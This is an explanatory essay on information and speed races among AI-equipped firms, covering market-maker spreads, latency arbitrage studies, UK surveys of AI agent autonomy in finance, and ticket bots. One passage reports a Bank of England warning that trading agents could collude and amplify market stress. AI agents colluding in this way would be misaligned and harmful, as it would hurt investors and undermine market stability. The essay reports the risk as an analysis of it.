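# Information races between AI-equipped firms and the stability of markets

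## Private information, prices and AI in markets: the background

An information race is a contest in which rival firms spend money to learn something, or to act on it, before the others do. Finance has the best-documented cases, partly because exchanges record every order and its time. A trader who hears of a company's poor results a moment early can sell the shares to someone who has not heard yet. Economists have found that much of the spending may do little for society, since the winner's gain is mostly somebody else's loss, and that markets full of fast automated traders have sometimes broken down for minutes at a time. Firms in many industries now use artificial intelligence to know first and to act first. Does their competition lead to waste or breakdown, as some research on finance suggests, and does the answer carry over to markets that work differently?

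### Hidden knowledge and the price of a trade

Both problems start from information asymmetry, which means that one side of a deal knows something relevant to its value that the other side does not. *The Market for "Lemons"* (George Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard example, used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that fits an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers again. The buyers fear adverse selection, the loss people take when they make an open offer and better-informed parties accept it mainly when it is bad for the person who made it.

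In financial markets the people who make open offers all day are market makers. A market maker posts two prices, a bid at which she will buy and a slightly higher ask at which she will sell. She earns the gap between them, the bid-ask spread, whenever a buyer and a seller come along in turn. Anyone who buys at the ask and at once sells back at the bid loses exactly the spread, which makes it a handy measure of liquidity, meaning how easily one can trade at once without moving the price much. (It is an incomplete measure. A market maker may quote a narrow spread for a hundred shares and want a far worse price for the next ten thousand.)

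A market maker has ordinary reasons to want a spread. She pays for staff and computers, and the shares she holds overnight may fall in value. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (1985) that adverse selection would produce a spread even if all of those costs were zero.

### The Glosten-Milgrom example

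In a simple model, an asset is worth either 90 or 110 with equal probability, so its average value is 100. A share m of traders know its true value. The rest trade for other reasons, such as paying a bill or investing savings, and are as likely to buy as to sell. Traders arrive one at a time and trade one unit each. The market maker cannot tell which traders know the value, and competition from other market makers pushes her to set prices at which she just breaks even.

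Start with the chance that the next trader buys. If the asset is worth 110, every informed trader buys and so do half of the others:

m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2

If it is worth 90, the informed traders all sell, and only half of the others buy, which gives (1 − m)/2.

So a purchase is a piece of evidence. The two values were equally likely beforehand and the two chances above add up to one, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the asset is worth 110, given that someone has just bought it, is simply (1 + m)/2. The market maker breaks even if her ask equals what the asset is worth on average in the cases where somebody buys:

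ask = 110 × (1 + m)/2 + 90 × (1 − m)/2 = 100 + 10m

The same steps for a sale give a bid of 100 − 10m, so the spread is 20m. When a fifth of traders are informed (m = 0.2), she quotes 98 and 102, a spread of 4. When half are informed, she quotes 95 and 105, a spread of 10.

Of 100 traders at m = 0.2, the 80 uninformed ones each pay 2 more than the asset is worth on average, or receive 2 less, so they lose 160 in total. The 20 informed ones each gain 8, because they buy at 102 when the asset is worth 110 or sell at 98 when it is worth 90, so they gain 160 in total. The uninformed traders' losses therefore fund the informed traders' gains, and the market maker breaks even.

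At m = 0.5, an informed trader gains only 5 per trade and an uninformed trader loses 5. Each additional informed trader therefore reduces the gains of the other informed traders and increases the losses of the uninformed. Now suppose that learning the asset's value takes research costing 6 per trade. At m = 0.2 research is profitable, so more traders take it up until the gain of 10(1 − m) falls to 6, at m = 0.4. The 60 uninformed traders then lose 4 each, 240 in all, and the 40 informed traders spend 240 on research. The informed traders' gains only cover their research costs, so no trader ends up richer and the whole 240 has been spent on learning the asset's value.

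The argument that such a race is wasteful leaves out that trades make prices more accurate. With m = 0.2, a single purchase raises the market maker's estimate of the asset's value from 100 to 102, and each purchase multiplies the odds that it is worth 110 by 1.5. She needs eight more purchases than sales to be 95% sure, which takes 40 trades on average if the asset is worth 110. With m = 0.5, each purchase triples the odds, and she needs only about six trades. A larger share of informed traders widens the spread but also makes the price accurate sooner. Whether the accuracy is worth the money depends on who uses the price and for what. A company that looks at its share price to decide on a new factory gains a good deal if the price is accurate this month instead of next year, but little if it is accurate after six trades instead of 40, when 40 trades take a second.

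An informed trader may know only what everyone else will know a fraction of a second later. In latency arbitrage, for example, a trader profits by trading against a posted price that public news has just made out of date.

### What AI-equipped firms do

A firm can use AI to read news and company filings, set its prices, choose what it buys and from whom, and bargain over terms. In the example, either side of the trade could use such software. If a fund's software spots a changed sentence about a loan in a filing within seconds, the fund joins the informed group, m goes up, and market makers widen their spreads. If the market makers install the same software, they correct their prices before the fund can trade, and the fund loses that advantage. The spread depends on the gap in knowledge between the two sides, so AI could narrow spreads as well as widen them. Motor insurance is an example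 of a narrowing gap. Drivers know more than their insurer about how they drive, but devices that record speed and braking give the insurer some of that knowledge. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes such devices as already widespread in motor insurance.

Most of this software only advises, but an AI agent takes actions itself, such as buying, selling or negotiating, with little or no human approval of each step. Developers build agents in two quite different ways.

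In the first, reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. Over thousands or millions of rounds, it tries actions, receives a score for each, such as profit, and shifts towards those that scored well. A pricing agent of this kind may use only its rival's last price and its own sales. No one programs its strategy, which depends heavily on the conditions in which it practised. The Bank of England points out that trading models that run without a person need far more good data than ordinary price prediction does, and many markets lack it. Neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most modern AI, can then behave unexpectedly when prices swing more than they did in the training data.

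The other kind of agent runs on a large language model, a system trained first to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, and then to follow instructions. The firm gives the agent a brief in ordinary words and access to tools, such as a search engine or an order form. The agent then repeatedly reads, picks a next step, uses a tool and reads the result. It can negotiate a supply contract on its first day, without practice in that particular market, because its training text included many contracts and negotiations. The drawback is that many firms rent the same few models, so their agents may behave alike. Researchers have begun to test this possibility in experiments with AI investors.

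The line between pricing programs trained by reinforcement learning and language models is blurry, because developers also use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models. The difference still matters when weighing evidence. A finding about simple pricing programs that have played a million rounds against each other may not hold for a language model given a one-paragraph brief, and vice versa.

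### How far firms have gone

In April 2025 most AI in trading belonged to neither group. According to the Bank of England, trading firms and hedge funds mainly used it for prediction. They tended to build their own models, which ran inside rule-based systems with a person in the loop. Their experiments had found no single technique that consistently beat the others, including older statistical methods. This is a little surprising given how much effort goes into the search, since more than half of the patents that high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms file now relate to AI, according to an International Monetary Fund count that the Bank cites. Lenders used established models to screen and score applicants, though the Bank thought this was in its infancy overall, and insurers widely used AI in pricing. AI agents were not yet widespread.

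Eighteen months later the picture had changed, at least on paper. On 26 October, the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. Those 105 firms answered as follows.

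| Level of autonomy | What the agent does | Share of firms | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Informs a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Action within restrictions | Carries out actions under rules that the firm sets beforehand | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts alone, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

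The shares add up to far more than 100% because one firm can use agents at several levels. The headline figure of 80% also includes much software that is not an AI agent in the sense above, because it only supports human decisions. The lower rows are the relevant ones for a race between machines, and the bottom row represents two firms.

The tasks agents perform matter as much as their autonomy. Firms most commonly use them for office productivity and writing code. About 16% of firms had agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either had them or planned to introduce them. In DIGIT's figures, at most 9% had agents trading, making payments or approving outcomes for customers, or planned to within the coming year.

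JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report from November. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to a European Central Bank forum in June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading firms mostly give autonomous AI lower-risk operational tasks but warned that this could change quickly, according to Euronext's account of the speech.

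The survey's numbers may be unreliable because firms reported on themselves, and a firm with no interest in AI seems less likely to finish a long questionnaire about it. The figures count firms, not trades, so two firms could account for a trivial share of the market or a large share of one part of it. The figures also don't show a trend in autonomy, because the 2% reported as fully autonomous in the regulators' 2024 survey was a share of all uses of AI, while the 2% in this survey is a share of firms.

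Breeden also quoted a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms worldwide already used agentic AI. The gap between 52% and 80% probably has more to do with who answered than with Britain. The law firm Burges Salmon counts 628 organisations in the Cambridge sample, of which 203 were financial technology companies and 149 established financial firms; the rest were AI vendors, central banks and other regulators. The uses look similar, though. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), four of the five most common uses were back-office tasks, with process automation first at 79%.

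### When harm is systemic

Whether a market breaks down depends partly on how many firms run autonomous agents and partly on what happens to everyone else when the agents go wrong. Harm is systemic when it spreads beyond the firms that made the mistake. If a fund's agent buys the wrong shares and loses its clients' money, the harm is not systemic, however large the sum, as long as the loss stops there. By contrast, the Bank of England sets out a scenario in which many banks build on the same flawed model component. They all misjudge the same risks, misprice their loans and lose money together, and then they cut lending to households and businesses that had nothing to do with the model.

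Harm may follow even when each firm manages its own risks well, because responses to a shock that make sense for each firm can do damage in the aggregate. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the financial system as a whole, made the same point about AI agents in November 2026. Agents that do exactly what their owners intended could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to react, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned in the same month that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

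By this definition, a race is not systemic just because it is wasteful. When the spread goes from 4 to 10, every uninformed trader pays a bit more, but trading continues. A market could easily have either waste or breakdown without the other.

Business Quarter reports that the committee judges the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited for now. But harm could also spread without trading agents, through firms' reliance on outside suppliers. These suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms in the October survey class as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and three companies account for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. 凤凰网 reported that only 24% of firms said they understood the outside systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

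## The speed race in stock trading

On a modern stock exchange, rival firms often get the same news at almost the same moment and compete only to act on it first. The winner can earn a large reward without knowing anything the others don't. Whether firms waste the money they spend on winning depends on whether being first has social value as well as private value, a distinction the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971).

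### What makes a race wasteful

Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge, which is early knowledge of something that time will reveal anyway, from discovery, which is knowledge that nobody would have without effort. Suppose hail has destroyed much of the wheat crop and the newspapers will report it tomorrow. A merchant pays a scout 30 to tell him today, buys a farmer's stored wheat for 100, and sells it for 140 after the news is out. The merchant gains 10 and the farmer misses out on 40, so together they are 30 worse off, and the scout has spent a day on a trip that produced no wheat. If the scout had returned in time for farmers elsewhere to plant a late crop, the trip might have been well worth the money.

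Foreknowledge can therefore be worth a great deal to its owner and nothing to society. A wasteful race is an information race whose prize is mostly a transfer from one party to another, so the rivals' spending adds little for anyone else.

There is a standard formula for how much they will spend. Gordon Tullock, in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), treated a contest as a lottery in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Say that n equal rivals compete for a prize R. If one firm spends x and each of the others spends y, its expected profit is

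R × x / (x + (n − 1)y) − x

The firm raises x until another pound of spending adds exactly a pound of expected winnings. Since the rivals are equal, x and y come out the same, at R(n − 1)/n² each, and so

total spending = R(n − 1)/n

If the prize is 100, two rivals each spend 25 and expect to make 25, so together they spend half the prize. Ten rivals each spend 9 and expect to make 1, so together they spend 90% of it. These figures assume a lottery in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. That is a fairly mild assumption for a speed race, where a slightly faster firm may win nearly every time. If the highest spender always wins, even two rivals together spend the whole prize on average, because each has a reason to spend slightly more than the other.

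Markets should give some reward for being informed. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could recover the cost of research. Nobody would then do any, and prices would have no information to reflect. In the earlier example of an asset worth 90 or 110, an informed trader's gain of 10(1 − m) per trade falls to zero when everyone is informed, so some traders have to stay uninformed for research to pay. Part of what informed traders gain from everyone else therefore pays for the research that makes prices informative.

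The argument applies to information that somebody has to work to find. It is much weaker for news that reaches every firm at once, because that news would get into prices even if nobody made money by being first.

### Sniping

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013, revised 2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, worked out how public news alone can start a race. Most exchanges keep a continuous limit order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Anyone can add, withdraw or accept an offer at any instant, and the exchange's computer processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

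In the model, a public signal, such as the price of a closely related security, shows everyone the value of a share. Investors with no special information arrive now and then, each needing to buy or sell one share. The other participants are trading firms, which try to buy below the signal and sell above it. A firm can see the signal a moment late for free, or pay for equipment that shows it sooner. Every firm that pays gets the same speed.

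The market maker in this set-up needs a spread even though she knows exactly what the share is worth and nobody knows more than she does, because other fast firms can trade at her old prices before she withdraws them. Without that risk, competition should push the gap between her two prices to zero. Suppose she is offering to sell at 100.10 when the signal jumps from 100 to 101. She sends a message to withdraw the offer, and at the same moment every other fast firm sends a message to buy at 100.10, which traders call sniping. With nine fast firms, including hers, nine messages arrive together and the exchange takes them in random order. Hers has a one-in-nine chance of coming first. Otherwise, she sells a share worth 101 for 100.10 and loses 0.90.

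She will go on posting prices only if investors pay her enough to make up for this. Write a for the number of investors who arrive per unit of time, b for the number of jumps, J for the size of a jump, s for the spread, N for the number of fast firms and c for what each pays for speed. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, the slides of a conference talk, gives the two conditions in this form:

a × s/2 = b × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

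a × s/2 = N × c

The left side of both conditions is the market maker's income from investors, each of whom pays her half the spread. The right side of the first is the total that snipers can win, which is the rate of jumps, times the chance that a jump is big enough to make her price worth trading against, times the average profit from doing so. She loses only (N − 1)/N of that total, because she wins one race in N. The remaining 1/N is what she could have made by sniping somebody else, and unless the spread covers that too, she will switch to sniping. The second condition holds because firms keep joining the race until it yields no profit, so their total spending on speed equals the total that snipers can win.

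With 9 investors and one jump of size 1 per unit of time, the first condition becomes 9 × s/2 = 1 − s/2, which gives a spread of 0.2. Investors then pay 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 per unit of time, which supports nine fast firms if speed costs each firm 0.1. The market maker takes in 0.9, loses 0.8 on average to snipers (0.9 in eight races out of nine) and pays 0.1 for speed, so she breaks even. Each of the eight snipers wins 0.9 in one race out of nine, or 0.1 on average, and spends it on speed. Because firms are free to join, the nine firms together spend the whole prize on speed, whereas nine rivals would spend 89% of it under the contest formula.

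The midpoint between the market maker's prices is right practically all the time, yet about 9% of trades happen at old prices.

If the nine firms could all agree not to buy speed, they would be equally slow, so they would snipe each other exactly as often and keep the 0.9. Each firm would then have a reason to break the agreement, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Investors would gain nothing from the agreement, because the spread of 0.2 they pay comes from the exchange's rule of processing orders one at a time, and the equipment only determines which firms collect it. Budish and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the rule with batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval and executes them together.

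### Why faster machines don't shrink the prize

The first condition alone determines the spread and the prize, and it includes neither the cost of speed nor the length of the head start. If the price of the best equipment tripled to 0.3, three firms would race instead of nine, and they would still spend 0.9 in total. If the price fell to 0.01, ninety firms would race and spend the same total. A head start of three millionths of a second is worth as much as one of three thousandths, as long as it decides who comes first.

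The prize does respond to the number of investors and the number of jumps. Keeping the jump size at 1, the first condition gives:

| Investors per unit of time | Jumps per unit of time | Spread | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.36 | 1.64 |

Spreads are widest in thinly traded stocks, where few investors share the cost of sniping. Spreads are also wider for large orders, for a similar reason. If only three of the nine investors want a second share, the market maker has to charge a spread of 0.5 on it, because snipers will take the second share as well as the first when her price is out of date.

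Budish and colleagues studied price data from 2005 to 2011 for two securities that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract (an agreement to trade later at a price fixed now) traded in Chicago, and the other is a fund whose shares trade in New York. In 2011 the two prices moved together almost perfectly over a minute, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was about 0.09 over 10 milliseconds and below 0.01 over one millisecond. When one price jumped, a trader could buy the cheaper security and sell the more expensive one before the other price followed.

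Arbitrage opportunities between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the matching exchange-traded fund in New York lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms spent heavily on speed over this period. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between the two cities, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years microwave links had cut it to 8.5 and made the cable obsolete. Yet the median profit per contract stayed near 0.08 index points throughout, except in the crisis of 2008, when it was somewhat higher. Total profits from these opportunities averaged about $75 million a year, ranging from $35 million in 2005 to $195 million in 2008.

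Some of that steadiness could be an artefact, because the calculation leaves out openings worth less than 0.05 index points and both securities trade in fixed price steps, which limited how far the median could fall. But if competition had been reducing the profit, more openings should have dropped below the cut-off and the number counted should have fallen. Instead, how far the futures price moved in a day explained 88% of the variation in the daily count. This is what the model predicts, at least for one pair of securities over seven years.

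### Counting the losers in London

Estimating a total for the whole market from one pair is hard, and ordinary exchange data don't help much because they record only changes to the list of offers. A firm that tried to snipe and came second changed nothing, so its attempt doesn't appear in the data, and researchers can't tell a race from an ordinary trade.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, identified the losers of speed races from the messages between traders and the exchange. When a firm tries to buy shares that are already gone, or tries to cancel an order after it has been filled, the exchange sends it a failure notice. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get the messages from the London Stock Exchange. The 2.2 billion messages covered the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

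The three researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same price in the same share, at least one succeeded, at least one failed, and their messages arrived at the same time. They treated two messages as simultaneous if the second sender could not yet have seen the result of the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to respond, so the window averaged about 200 microseconds.

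By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because it happened to go through a slower part of the exchange's system. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day and accounted for 22% of the day's trading volume.

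Six firms won 82% of the races. They also lost most of them, which fits the model's picture of a few equally fast firms taking turns by luck. The model fits less well on who gets hurt. In its simplest version the market maker is a fast firm that tries to cancel in time, but in London attempts to cancel were fairly rare and buyers or sellers hitting a posted price won about 90% of races. Participants outside the top six posted 58% of the offers that the racers took. So the snipers' usual victims were slower market makers and investors, many of whom could hardly have won. (Aquilina and colleagues extended the model to show that slow firms can break even at the same spread, since they never pay for speed.)

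The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Race profits added up to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. The second figure comes to 53 pence on £10,000 of shares, a negligible amount for a household. But large British shares are cheap to trade. The average effective spread, the gap that investors actually paid, was just over 3 basis points. Race profits equalled about 17% of what investors outside the races paid in spreads, and Aquilina and colleagues concluded that trading would be 17% cheaper without latency arbitrage.

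The 17% figure depends heavily on the time window. It drops to 7% if messages must arrive within 50 microseconds of each other and rises to 42% with a window of 3 milliseconds, though a window that long probably includes some trades that were not races. The figure also assumes that competition would force market makers to pass the whole saving on to investors. The London data can't be used to test this assumption because they come from a single set of rules.

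The researchers estimated a worldwide total by applying the London rate to trading volumes elsewhere. This gave about £60 million a year for Britain and a little under $5 billion for the world's stock markets in 2018, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Three American exchange groups account for nearly 60% of the world total, although the study has no American data. In the United States the same share trades on many more exchanges, so snipers have more old prices to trade against, and the American figure could well be higher. The estimate also excludes futures, bonds and currencies, where near-identical securities are common. But the rate is from 2015, and firms may have changed how they trade since then.

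Five billion dollars is an estimate of the prize, which is not quite the same as the waste. In the model, firms keep joining until they have spent the whole prize, but a market in which six firms win 82% of races looks less open to new entrants. Six equal rivals would spend 83% of the prize under the contest formula and keep the rest as profit, which is a transfer from investors rather than a loss to society. If an exchange charges far more for a fast connection than the connection costs to provide, part of the spending is a transfer as well. Society's loss is mainly the cost of the engineers, towers and custom hardware, which nobody outside the firms knows very well.

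### What fast trading gives back

Defenders of high-speed trading reply that it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, as Romero (2015) reported in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. There is good evidence for part of this claim. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) that when the New York Stock Exchange moved its shares to automatic quotation in stages in 2003, spreads in large companies' shares narrowed as computers took over more of the trading. Jonathan Brogaard, Hendershott and Ryan Riordan found in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014) that fast firms on Nasdaq tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors.

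The first finding is about replacing people with computers, whereas the speed race is narrower and came later. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Budish and colleagues accept that computers narrowed spreads but argue that spreads are still wider than they need to be.

Two natural experiments come closer to isolating the effect of speed, and at first sight their results disagree. Rain between Chicago and New York weakens microwave signals, so the fastest firms lose their lead over the rest. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020) that adverse selection and trading costs fell when this happened. But Brogaard and colleagues found in *Trading Fast and Slow* (2015) that liquidity improved when the Stockholm exchange offered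 its customers a faster connection.

The difference seems to depend on who bought the speed. In Stockholm, it was mainly market makers, who wanted to avoid being caught with outdated quotes, whereas the microwave links helped firms that traded against other people's quotes. The second use dominates in the London data. It is therefore fairly likely that the last few microseconds of speed cost investors more than they bring, although the evidence comes from a handful of markets.

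The claim that the speed race improves prices is harder to test, but updating prices 50 microseconds sooner is unlikely to change anyone's decision. Budish observes in his slides that a company releases its quarterly earnings once in 8 billion milliseconds. Fast trading may even make prices less informative. Brian Weller, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), measured how much of the news in American companies' earnings announcements was already in their share prices beforehand. The amount was roughly a tenth lower for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading. One explanation is the problem that Grossman and Stiglitz described. If fast firms detect a researcher's orders and trade ahead of them, research becomes less profitable and investors do less of it.

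### From sending messages to reading the news

When the S&P 500 future jumps, the implication for a fund that tracks the index is obvious. A 200-page company filing is harder to interpret. Every firm can download it at the same second, but an analyst may take hours to work out what it implies for the share price. Aquilina and colleagues describe a grey area between public and private information, where one firm understands a signal slightly before the rest. Much of what firms now do with language models belongs there, because the text is public but a firm's interpretation of it is private for a while.

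Suppose, in the model of sniping, that the one jump per unit of time now comes from a filing that only one fund's software can interpret quickly. The market maker loses to that fund every time, so to break even she needs 9 × s/2 = 1 − s/2, which again gives a spread of 0.2. The fund collects 0.9, less whatever the software costs. Now suppose eight more firms, including the market maker, buy equally good software for 0.1 each. This is the original nine-firm race. The market maker still usually loses, because eight other firms are as fast as she is. The bid-ask spread is still 0.2 and investors still pay 0.9, so they gain nothing from the wider use of the software, and the nine firms now spend the whole 0.9 on it.

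That arithmetic leaves out the reading's value to people who do not trade. On this point, the AI race starts with a better case than the cable race did. If a price takes a day to absorb a dull but important filing, software that cuts this to a minute gives everyone who trades that afternoon a fairer price. A program that connects a supplier's accounts with a customer's falling sales may also find something no analyst would have noticed. Hirshleifer would have called that discovery, and Grossman and Stiglitz's argument for rewarding it applies in full. Once several firms can do the same reading within a second, further spending goes mostly on foreknowledge.

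Research on news headlines suggests that this shift has begun. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, since revised), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked language models whether each headline was good or bad for the company, using only headlines from after the models' training data ended. The answers predicted later returns, particularly for small companies and bad news, and larger models generally did better. The profits from trading on the answers shrank as the use of language models spread, as one would expect if other traders were making the same inference sooner. But trading small companies' shares is expensive, so some of the profit may never have been available to anyone.

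Evidence on who gains is thinner. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Jinfei Sheng, Zheng Sun, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang, 2024) inferred from hedge funds' trades how far they relied on generative AI. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the funds that adopted the technology earned risk-adjusted returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than the others. This was an early period, when most rivals had not caught up, and the adopters also employed more AI specialists, who might have helped in other ways. If the sniping model applies here, the advantage should fade as the same tools reach everyone. Ordinary investors may be using them too. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, 2024) found that trading volume fell when ChatGPT went offline, most of all in companies with fresh news. But more trading does not necessarily bring better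 returns, and an investor who reads a headline with a chatbot is still minutes behind a fund that does it automatically.

Trading firms are spending far more on computing than the Chicago cable cost. In January 2025 XTX Markets, a London firm that trades on machine-learning forecasts, announced an investment of more than €1 billion in data centres in Finland. That is roughly fourteen times the total annual profit from latency arbitrage in Britain, so the firm must be after more than the gains from trading on outdated prices in London. Forecasts of a price a minute or an hour ahead can be valuable to market makers as well as to those trading against them, so not all of this spending should be counted as part of a wasteful race.

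AI chips are also more useful to others than a straight cable or a microwave tower placed to save half a millisecond, because they can do other work once a fund no longer needs them. High-Flyer, a Chinese fund, built a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips for its trading research. In 2023 its founder set up DeepSeek, an AI company that has released its language models for anyone to download. This case is probably unusual.

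Speed still limits what a language model can do in a race. A large model that needs half a second to read a headline takes about six thousand times as long as the average London race, which lasted 79 microseconds. A firm that wants the first trade will use a small, specialised program that recognises a few phrases, and leave the large model to interpret the rest of the document. Few financial firms yet let agents trade, which adds further delay. While a person or an older rule-based system makes the final decision, firms will compete over reading in seconds or hours. If they let agents make that decision, more written news will produce the sort of jump that everyone can act on at once. In the worked example, raising the number of such jumps from one to two per unit of time widens the spread from 0.20 to 0.36.

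## Races to be first in other markets

Many markets outside finance also reward whoever gets there first, and some of those races are worth having. Three questions help to pick out the wasteful ones:

1. Is there a fixed prize, which the racing does nothing to enlarge?
2. Does the market's rule award it to whoever arrives first?
3. Would anyone lose if every racer were slower by the same amount?

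A race is wasteful when the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no. The London share races come very close to that, since hardly anyone would notice if every firm's messages took a thousandth of a second longer. The last question has to be about all the racers together, because a firm that slowed down on its own would lose. "Anyone" includes customers and people who never trade but rely on the price.

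### Concert tickets

Artists often price tickets below what they would resell for. If an $80 ticket would resell for $150, whoever buys it first gains $70. The hall has a fixed number of seats and the website sells them in order of arrival, so if every buyer were an hour slower, the same number of people would attend.

Resale complicates this because it can change who gets the seat. Suppose a fan who values the $80 ticket at $90 buys it before a fan who values it at $200 can. If the second fan then buys it from the first for $150, the seat goes to someone who values it $110 more. But the chance to resell also attracts brokers, and a broker who expects to get $150 for the ticket will spend up to $70 to beat the fans to it. If he spends the full $70, the net gain from resale is $40 instead of $110.

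Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, estimated how these two effects balance out. (Rent-seeking is economists' term for spending money to capture a gain rather than to create one.) An early version of the study, Sorensen and Leslie's *Ticket Resale* (2007), describes how they matched Ticketmaster's detailed sales records for several hundred rock concerts in the summer of 2004 with resales of tickets to the same concerts on eBay and StubHub.

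Sales records don't show how hard anyone tried to be early, so the economists inferred it from a model. In the model, fans and brokers decide how much effort to put into arriving early before the resale market opens, knowing roughly what each ticket will fetch there. The economists estimated that resale at the observed level raised the total value of the seats by 5% on average, by moving them to people who valued them more. Extra effort in the race for tickets used up a third of that gain, leaving a little over 3%.

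The estimate of a third is fairly uncertain. In a 2009 draft, *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, the same economists found that half of the gain was lost, but they also counted the transaction costs of resale. Both estimates cover only the additional effort that resale causes. Fans would race for an $80 ticket worth $150 to them even if nobody could resell it, so the total loss from selling seats this way is higher.

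### Ticket bots and the law against them

Software has become a much larger part of the race to buy tickets since 2004. A ticket bot is a program that automatically opens accounts, joins the online queue and buys tickets. According to Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory*, a bot's account completes the purchase much faster than a person can once it reaches the front of the queue. The bot's owner then sells the tickets on sites such as StubHub and Viagogo, where no price cap applies. In 2017 Britain outlawed using bots to get round purchase limits, and the European Union banned ticket bots in 2022.

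The United States had acted earlier, with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. According to *FTC and AGs Rally for Fans in Ticketmaster and Live Nation Lawsuit* (Singer, Chun and Stempson, 2025), the act prohibits anyone from circumventing the technical measures that a ticket site uses to enforce purchase limits or other rules. It also prohibits selling tickets obtained that way if the seller took part in the circumvention, could control it, or should have known about it.

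For years the authorities hardly used the BOTS Act. In March 2025 an executive order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, to make the Act a priority. In August the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket reseller, for allegedly exceeding the limits on ticket purchases for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. Moderelli (2025) noted in *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* that this was only the second enforcement of the Act.

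A month later the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. Ticketmaster collected $11 billion in fees on first sales and resales combined between 2019 and 2024, according to the FTC figure reported in Claims Journal's *Ticketmaster, Live Nation Sued by FTC Over Ticket Resales* (2025). A company that earns a fee each time a ticket changes hands has a weak incentive to keep brokers out. Ticketing was still an FTC priority in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026).

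Key Investment Group argued in its defence that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts but no bots. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland rejected this argument and refused to dismiss the case, as Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*. The case is still undecided. The judge's reading makes sense by the three questions, because people opening accounts by hand waste as much as a program that does the same.

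It is less clear whether enforcing ticket limits would reduce the waste. In the example above, a limit of four tickets caps one buyer's winnings at $280, which is too little to justify building much software. A broker who gets around the limit may win hundreds of times as much, which can justify a much larger investment. Enforcing the limit should therefore shift tickets from brokers to fans and remove the reason to invest heavily in speed. But as long as tickets cost $80, the total prize stays the same, and fans will compete for it with their own time. Only a different way of selling tickets, such as an auction, would remove the prize.

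### When AI agents do the shopping

A ticket site makes first come, first served a rule for its customers. In a market where AI agents shop for people, the agents' own habits might also favor whoever comes first.

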